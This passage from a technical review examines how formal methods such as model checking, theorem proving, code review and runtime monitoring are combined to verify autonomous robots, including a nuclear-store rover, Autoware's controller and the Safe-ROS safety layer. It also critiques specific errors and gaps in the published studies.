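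Another part of the agent's contract contains a logical slip. For every i, it requires the rover to go to the entrance if there is no waypoint i + 1, but it omits the condition that the rover is at waypoint i. Since there is no waypoint 13, the requirement always applies for i = 12. Taken literally, the contract requires the rover to head for the entrance immediately, while another guarantee requires it to inspect any uninspected waypoint it is at, and no single command can do both. The team added the missing condition when they translated the contract for AJPF, so they checked the agent against the corrected version. An automated theorem prover would probably have found the contradiction in the original.

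### Checking the four nodes

The team had a different problem when they translated the guarantee that the agent inspects each waypoint for use in AJPF. They again wrote a separate formula for each waypoint. Their first version for waypoint 4 required, roughly, that if the agent believes it has arrived there and there is no danger, it eventually performs the action "inspect". But that action does not specify a waypoint, so the formula would still be true if the rover skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5.

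Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and verified a second version, in which the agent eventually believes it has inspected the waypoint. The agent adds this belief, with the waypoint's number, immediately after each inspection. The printed formula leaves the number out again, presumably by mistake. The first version shows the risk of translating contracts by hand, since the model checker can correctly prove something weaker than the guarantee.

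To test navigation, a test agent drove the rover to random points in the store, and the team compared each goal with the rover's true position in Gazebo. Over 47 runs the error averaged 21.4 cm and ranged from 8 to 43 cm. The team had set the navigation software's tolerance to 25 cm, so they concluded that the node met its contract. The average is within the tolerance, but the worst run is not, even if the tolerance applies separately to the x and y coordinates, which would allow a distance of up to 25√2 cm, or about 35 cm.

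The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 mm and infers that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm from its goal. A standard deviation that small is impossible, because the best and worst runs are 13.4 cm below and 21.6 cm above the average. Even if the other 45 runs were as close to the average as they could be, the standard deviation would be about √(648/47), or 3.7 cm. The team may have meant 4 cm. A count of the runs that stopped more than 25 cm from the goal would be more useful, since one such miss in 47 runs, if typical, would mean about a 23% chance of at least one miss on a tour of 12 waypoints.

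The localisation check was the weakest. The reviewers saw that the node's message format holds only one position at a time, which is enough for the contract but does not show that the position is correct. They chose code review because the simulated sensors had no noise, so a simulation would have revealed little. For a regulator, they suggest tests on a physical robot. An incorrect position estimate might explain the 43 cm error, since the rover navigates by its estimated position and the experiment measured its true one.

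The team checked the radiation sensor's guarantees by hand, using Hoare logic, a method for proving what is true before and after each step of a program. They applied it to a short model of the node rather than its actual code. The model has two comparisons, one for each threshold. The proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250. This does not affect the reasoning, but software would catch this sort of error.

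To use the monitors, the developers had to add code that published some of the agent's beliefs, such as which waypoint it thought it had reached. They then timed a tour in which the rover found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and turned back. They compared times with and without monitors, averaged over 30 runs, and called the overhead negligible. Monitoring did not noticeably slow this mission, but the rover spent most of the tour driving, which could hide small delays in handling messages. The printed monitor for the agent omits parts of two guarantees, including the condition that the rover has inspected a waypoint before it moves on.

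Contracts make a node easier to replace, because developers need to check only that the new node meets the old contract. Luckcuck and colleagues tried this with a second version of the agent, which they modelled and verified in Dafny. The contract requires the rover to move to the next waypoint, but the Dafny condition allows a move to any waypoint, so an agent that sent the rover back and forth between two waypoints could meet it. The example illustrates how replacement would work, but the Dafny proof does not establish that the new agent meets the full contract.

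### Limits of the method

Many of these problems come from the lack of a formal link between a contract and the check on its node. Luckcuck and colleagues accept this gap deliberately, because it lets developers use any technique, including tests and code review. That is reasonable for a vision system that nobody can verify formally, but harder to justify for the agent, where both the contract and the property are already in logic and software could do at least some of the translation.

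The developers also apply the joining rules by hand, though the team plans to automate them. The paper omits proofs that the rules are sound. The proof for nodes in sequence is short, as shown above, but the rule for several inputs depends on the persistence assumption. The rules also assume that a node takes one item of data at a time and produces at most one, which makes bursts of messages awkward to handle.

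VANDA monitors only guarantees. Its team argues that most assumptions follow from other nodes' guarantees and that fewer checks mean less overhead. The first reason holds between software nodes, but not where inputs come from the outside world. If a faulty sensor produced a negative reading, no monitor would check the assumption the reading violated. Ferrando and colleagues instead monitored assumptions about their Mars rover's surroundings. The VANDA team acknowledges that assumption monitors could help with diagnosis and says VANDA could generate them.

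The method's most serious limit appeared when the team applied the rules to Bourbouh and colleagues' grid-world rover. They could derive that the rover recharges fully when it needs to, but not that its battery never runs flat. Luckcuck and colleagues explain that the earlier study started from the battery requirement and checked it against the contracts, whereas their rules derive properties from the contracts alone. They consider their approach more flexible, especially where a system might have unexpected emergent properties.

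That explanation is incomplete. Each rule concludes that some node's guarantee eventually holds, so the rules can only derive guarantees that someone has already written. "The battery never runs flat" is a claim about every moment, and a chain of "eventually" statements cannot establish it. Many safety requirements, including keeping clear of obstacles and staying out of high radiation, must also hold at every moment. For these, it is better to start from the requirement and check it, as Bourbouh and colleagues did.

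### A confidence score of 75%

It is unclear how confident developers should be in a result that joins a proof, some simulations and a code review. Farrell and colleagues proposed a score in their 2019 sketch. Their example was a planetary rover with four nodes and three kinds of check (testing, simulation-based testing and formal methods), which gave 12 possible pairings of node and check. Testing alone suited the vision node, all three checks suited the planner and the agent, and both kinds of testing suited the hardware interface. The total was 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 9 out of 12, "resulting in a confidence measure of 75%".

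They have a sound reason for counting techniques. A proof usually covers a simplified model, while a test can run the real code, so each can find faults that the other misses. But the score gives one quick test as much weight as a thousand careful ones. It also doesn't depend on which nodes the checks cover. A rover with all three checks on every node except vision would also score 75%, although a vision fault could lead the planner to drive it off a cliff. And the ticks recorded which techniques *might* be used on each node, so the rover could score 75% before anyone had checked anything.

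The nuclear-store rover's design-time checks would earn only 3 out of 12 points on this scale, or 4 if code review counted as testing, even though the team carried out those checks. The 2020 sketch kept a similar table but dropped the percentage, and Luckcuck and colleagues left measuring confidence to future work.

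## How often methods are combined, and the alternatives

The case studies and the contract method come from one group and its collaborators. Farrell and Luckcuck have helped compile two surveys of how researchers in general verify robots. In both surveys, most studies used a single formal method.

### Two surveys

For the 2019 journal article *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell, Dennis, Dixon and Fisher searched Google Scholar in May 2018. They checked the first five pages of results and kept papers from 2007 onwards. They looked at 156 papers, of which 63 were in scope. Among these, 32 used model checking, three used theorem proving and eight (13%) used integrated formal methods.

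The figure of eight depends on some debatable choices. The team counted formal methods paired with informal notations, such as software diagrams, but left out frameworks that offer several tools, because users normally pick only one of them. For two of the eight studies, the survey's tables list only timed automata, a matching temporal logic and Uppaal, which is ordinary use of one model checker. But the eight exclude the studies of the vehicle platoon and the reconfigurable satellite, which came from outside the main search, although the team discussed both as notable examples of integration.

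*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) searched three databases for work from 2007 to 2024 and got 20,764 results. Keyword filters reduced these to 428 papers, and further reading left 181. Of these, 136 (75%) used one formal approach and 31 (17%) combined several. The survey does not explain the other 14. It counts methods as combined even if researchers only applied them to different components or at different stages, so the 17% may include studies that never connected their results.

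Azaiez and colleagues report the 17% as a rise from 13%, but warn that comparing the surveys "is not straightforward" because they used broader search terms and more sources. The rise is too small to show a trend. If the true share had stayed the same, samples of 63 and 181 papers would still differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. Adding the two platoon papers and the satellite paper to the earlier survey would have raised its count to 11 out of 66, also 17%.

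They also warn that their search terms named model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification but not combinations of methods. Combined methods may therefore be more common than the survey suggests. The team also left out Springer Link, partly because it did not allow bulk downloads of results. Springer publishes the proceedings of iFM, the conference where Farrell and colleagues presented their 2018 argument. The team could find iFM papers only through Google Scholar, where the download tool stopped at 999 results, so the search had weak coverage of a conference where researchers who integrate formal methods are especially likely to publish.

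Even perfect counts would show only how often researchers combine methods, not whether robots need them to. Someone who model-checks a single controller has no reason to use a second method, and the paper is no evidence about the rest of the robot. A team may also combine two methods because it already knows both. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a component based on machine learning or similar techniques, where one formal method seems least likely to be enough. Better evidence would come from teams that kept using one method until it failed, as Bourbouh and colleagues did with Kind2.

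Luckcuck and colleagues went back to 56 papers from the 2019 survey and judged whether their contract method would apply to the system in each.

| Judgement | Papers | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 20 | nine single components of larger systems, 11 modular systems |
| Unsuitable | 20 | swarms and other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members |
| Unsuitable | 4 | monolithic systems, with no separate modules |
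| Borderline | 10 | nine fixed-size teams of robots or similar systems, and one failed attempt at verification |

These categories add up to 54, not 56. The check suggests that contracts would fit about a third of published examples, but the team did not try the method on any of these systems, so it is not known whether contracts would improve the verification. Only three of the 20 suitable papers verified ROS nodes. Nine covered just one component, which shows how common such narrow studies are.

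### One logic for software and motion

The four monolithic systems were mostly simple controllers for moving vehicles, and the researchers who verified them wanted to show that they avoided obstacles. For a robot like this, a single logic may be enough. KeYmaera and KeYmaera X use differential dynamic logic, which describes the software as a program and the motion as differential equations. A typical safety property has the form

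start → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

Here ctrl is one decision by the software, plant is the motion that follows, and the star means the pair repeats any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". For the barrel robot, the property could be that if it starts far enough from a wall, it never hits it, however many decisions it makes. A single proof covers both software and motion, which avoids the risk of combining two separate results incorrectly.

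Mitsch and colleagues, for example, used one logic for the whole design of the ground rover they verified. They later allowed for imperfect sensors and proved that the rover makes progress as well as avoiding collisions. But they also used a second technique, generating runtime monitors from the verified model to check the real robot against it. The 2019 survey describes this as a way to reduce the problems caused by the reality gap.

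A recent study of a self-driving car shows why. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied Autoware, an open-source driving system built on the second version of ROS. One of its nodes steers the car and sets its acceleration so that it follows a planned route. Ishii first wrote a detailed model of this node and the car, but the trigonometric functions in the steering equations made its properties hard to prove in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler model by Bohrer and colleagues, which tracks the next target point from the car's point of view:

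x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a.

The target is x metres ahead and y metres to the left, v is the car's speed, a is its acceleration and k is the curvature of its path. If the car drives straight, k is 0 and x shrinks at speed v. The simpler model lets the controller set any k and a within certain limits, so that the model should cover whatever Autoware's real controller does.

Ishii proved that the car in this model stays close to its planned position and speed. The proof applies to Autoware only if the software stays within the model's limits, so Ishii recorded simulated drives and checked them against those limits. In these drives the car came within about 0.2–0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 metres per second of its target speeds.

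Ishii simplified the model to make the proof manageable, and a more powerful prover might handle the detailed equations. But the monitoring was necessary because the proof was about a model, not Autoware's code. The drives took place in simulators, so they don't show whether a real car would behave the same way.

### One notation for several tools

Another option is to write one model and let software translate it for several tools. RoboChart, a notation from the University of York, describes a robot's software as state machines. Its companion program, RoboTool, translates the state machines into CSP for the model checker FDR4 and into the input language of PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. Researchers can also translate them for the theorem prover Isabelle.

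Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automated more of this process in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. An engineer fills in an English template for each requirement, then software turns it into a formal property and adds the results of the checks to the assurance case. The team tried this on four systems, including a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a robot that removes screws and adapts when it meets a new type. If the robot's software changes but its requirements don't, the tools can repeat the checks and update the case automatically.

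This would avoid much of the manual work that Bourbouh and colleagues did to compare models in different languages. It is an alternative to contracts, but it still integrates several formal methods. It also covers only what developers can describe in RoboChart, which excludes much of a vision system. And the model still has to match the program on the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues note that RoboTool can generate C++ code but cannot yet deploy it in ROS automatically.

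Rafiq, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, took a similar model-based approach to a robot that inspects tunnels. They checked the software that runs its mission and supervises its safety, first as two separate controllers and then together. Checking them together is important because two controllers that each work alone can still block or contradict each other. The models covered 29 behaviours, including responses to gas, water and poor visibility. As in the work on RoboChart, the results are about design models.

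Fisher has also worked with RoboChart. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) proposed keeping a robot's assurance case up to date during design, during operation and after developers change the robot. They have built only the design stage so far. Their example robot patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down at a warning level of radiation and halts at a critical level.

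They used FDR4 to check a RoboChart model, for instance to confirm that each radiation reading leads to the right speed. FDR4 does not handle chance events, so they used PRISM for questions such as how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone. They also used PRISM to check the speed in each mode, which overlaps with their FDR4 checks. The study therefore shows PRISM's added value more clearly than FDR4's. When someone changes a PRISM property, the team's software repeats the check and updates the assurance case. A person still has to link the RoboChart results by hand.

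One of the PRISM properties does not match its description. The paper describes it as a guarantee that the robot always switches to its slower mode when radiation is at the warning level, but the formula requires that, with probability 1, the robot is *at some moment* in the slower mode while radiation is at that level. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second could satisfy this, and a robot that never met such radiation would violate it. Templates like those of Yan and colleagues could help prevent this kind of mistake.

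At critical radiation levels, the robot halts where it is and waits for someone to retrieve it, although the paper's discussion calls this "immediate withdrawal". Halting could leave it in the most dangerous part of the store. Engineers have to decide whether that is safe, even if a model checker confirms that the robot halts.

### Verifying only a safety layer

It may take less work to leave most of the robot unverified and add a small, verified layer that can override it. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this with a four-wheeled inspection robot in *Safe-ROS*. Ordinary ROS software drives the robot. A separate Gwendolen agent has a single plan, to order a stop if the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A node between the navigation software and the wheels normally passes on speed commands, but replaces them with zero after the agent orders a stop.

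The main advantage is that nobody has to verify the path planner, which is far more complicated than the agent. In a simulated nuclear store, the layer stopped the robot several times, even after the team had adjusted the planner to keep the robot away from obstacles. In a laboratory, the team moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

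The formal results are weaker than these tests. Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to check that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. The requirement was to stop *immediately*, but AJPF cannot express a deadline. The check therefore sets no limit on the delay, and a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

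In the AJPF check, the printed code for the agent's perceptions randomly generates the perception that the robot has stopped, but never that an obstacle is too close. If that code is complete, the property holds trivially, because the situation the property covers never arises.

The team used Dafny to model the node that passes on speed commands, and proved that it outputs zero whenever a command arrives after a stop order. In the model, the node outputs nothing until the next command arrives, so the proof does not show that the robot stops if the navigation software crashes and sends no more commands.

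A safety layer guards only against the dangers someone has listed. This one would not keep the robot out of high radiation or stop it from tipping over on a slope. Benjumea and colleagues accept that their approach suits places where developers can state the hazards explicitly, as they often can in nuclear work. They also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe. In their prototype, the layer shares its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. They intend to use separate hardware in a final version.

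Safe-ROS reduces how much a team has to verify, but its developers still used a model checker, a program verifier and physical tests. One formal tool might have been enough, since a few lines of Dafny could express the agent's only rule. The physical tests would be harder to drop, because neither formal tool covered the real scanner or wheels.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Better automation could remove some of the reasons for combining methods. Ishii might not have needed the simpler model of the car, and Kamali and colleagues might not have had to split up the platoon. AI could help, at least by writing specifications. Yan and colleagues say that researchers have used language models to translate English requirements into temporal logic, but "with limited accuracy". They were describing earlier studies, and newer models may be more accurate. Even an accurate translation would not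 reveal an error in the original requirement.

The gap between a model and the program it represents also remains partly because closing it takes work. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call the step from model to code the "last link" and say it needs a formal translation. The seL4 team closed this gap for an operating-system kernel, and proofs that took less work could make that practical for more of a robot's software.

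The gap between a model and the physical world would remain. No proof about software can establish that a laser scanner will detect a glass door, or that wheels will grip a wet floor. In *IDDMBSE*, Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland describe a process they developed in which a robot's design has to pass formal verification, statistical tests in simulation and runtime monitoring. They give related reasons for combining these methods: formal models quickly lose fidelity, tests cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot guide the design. Faster provers would allow more detailed models, but engineers would still need measurements from a real robot to check both those models and the simulator, which is itself a model, against the world.
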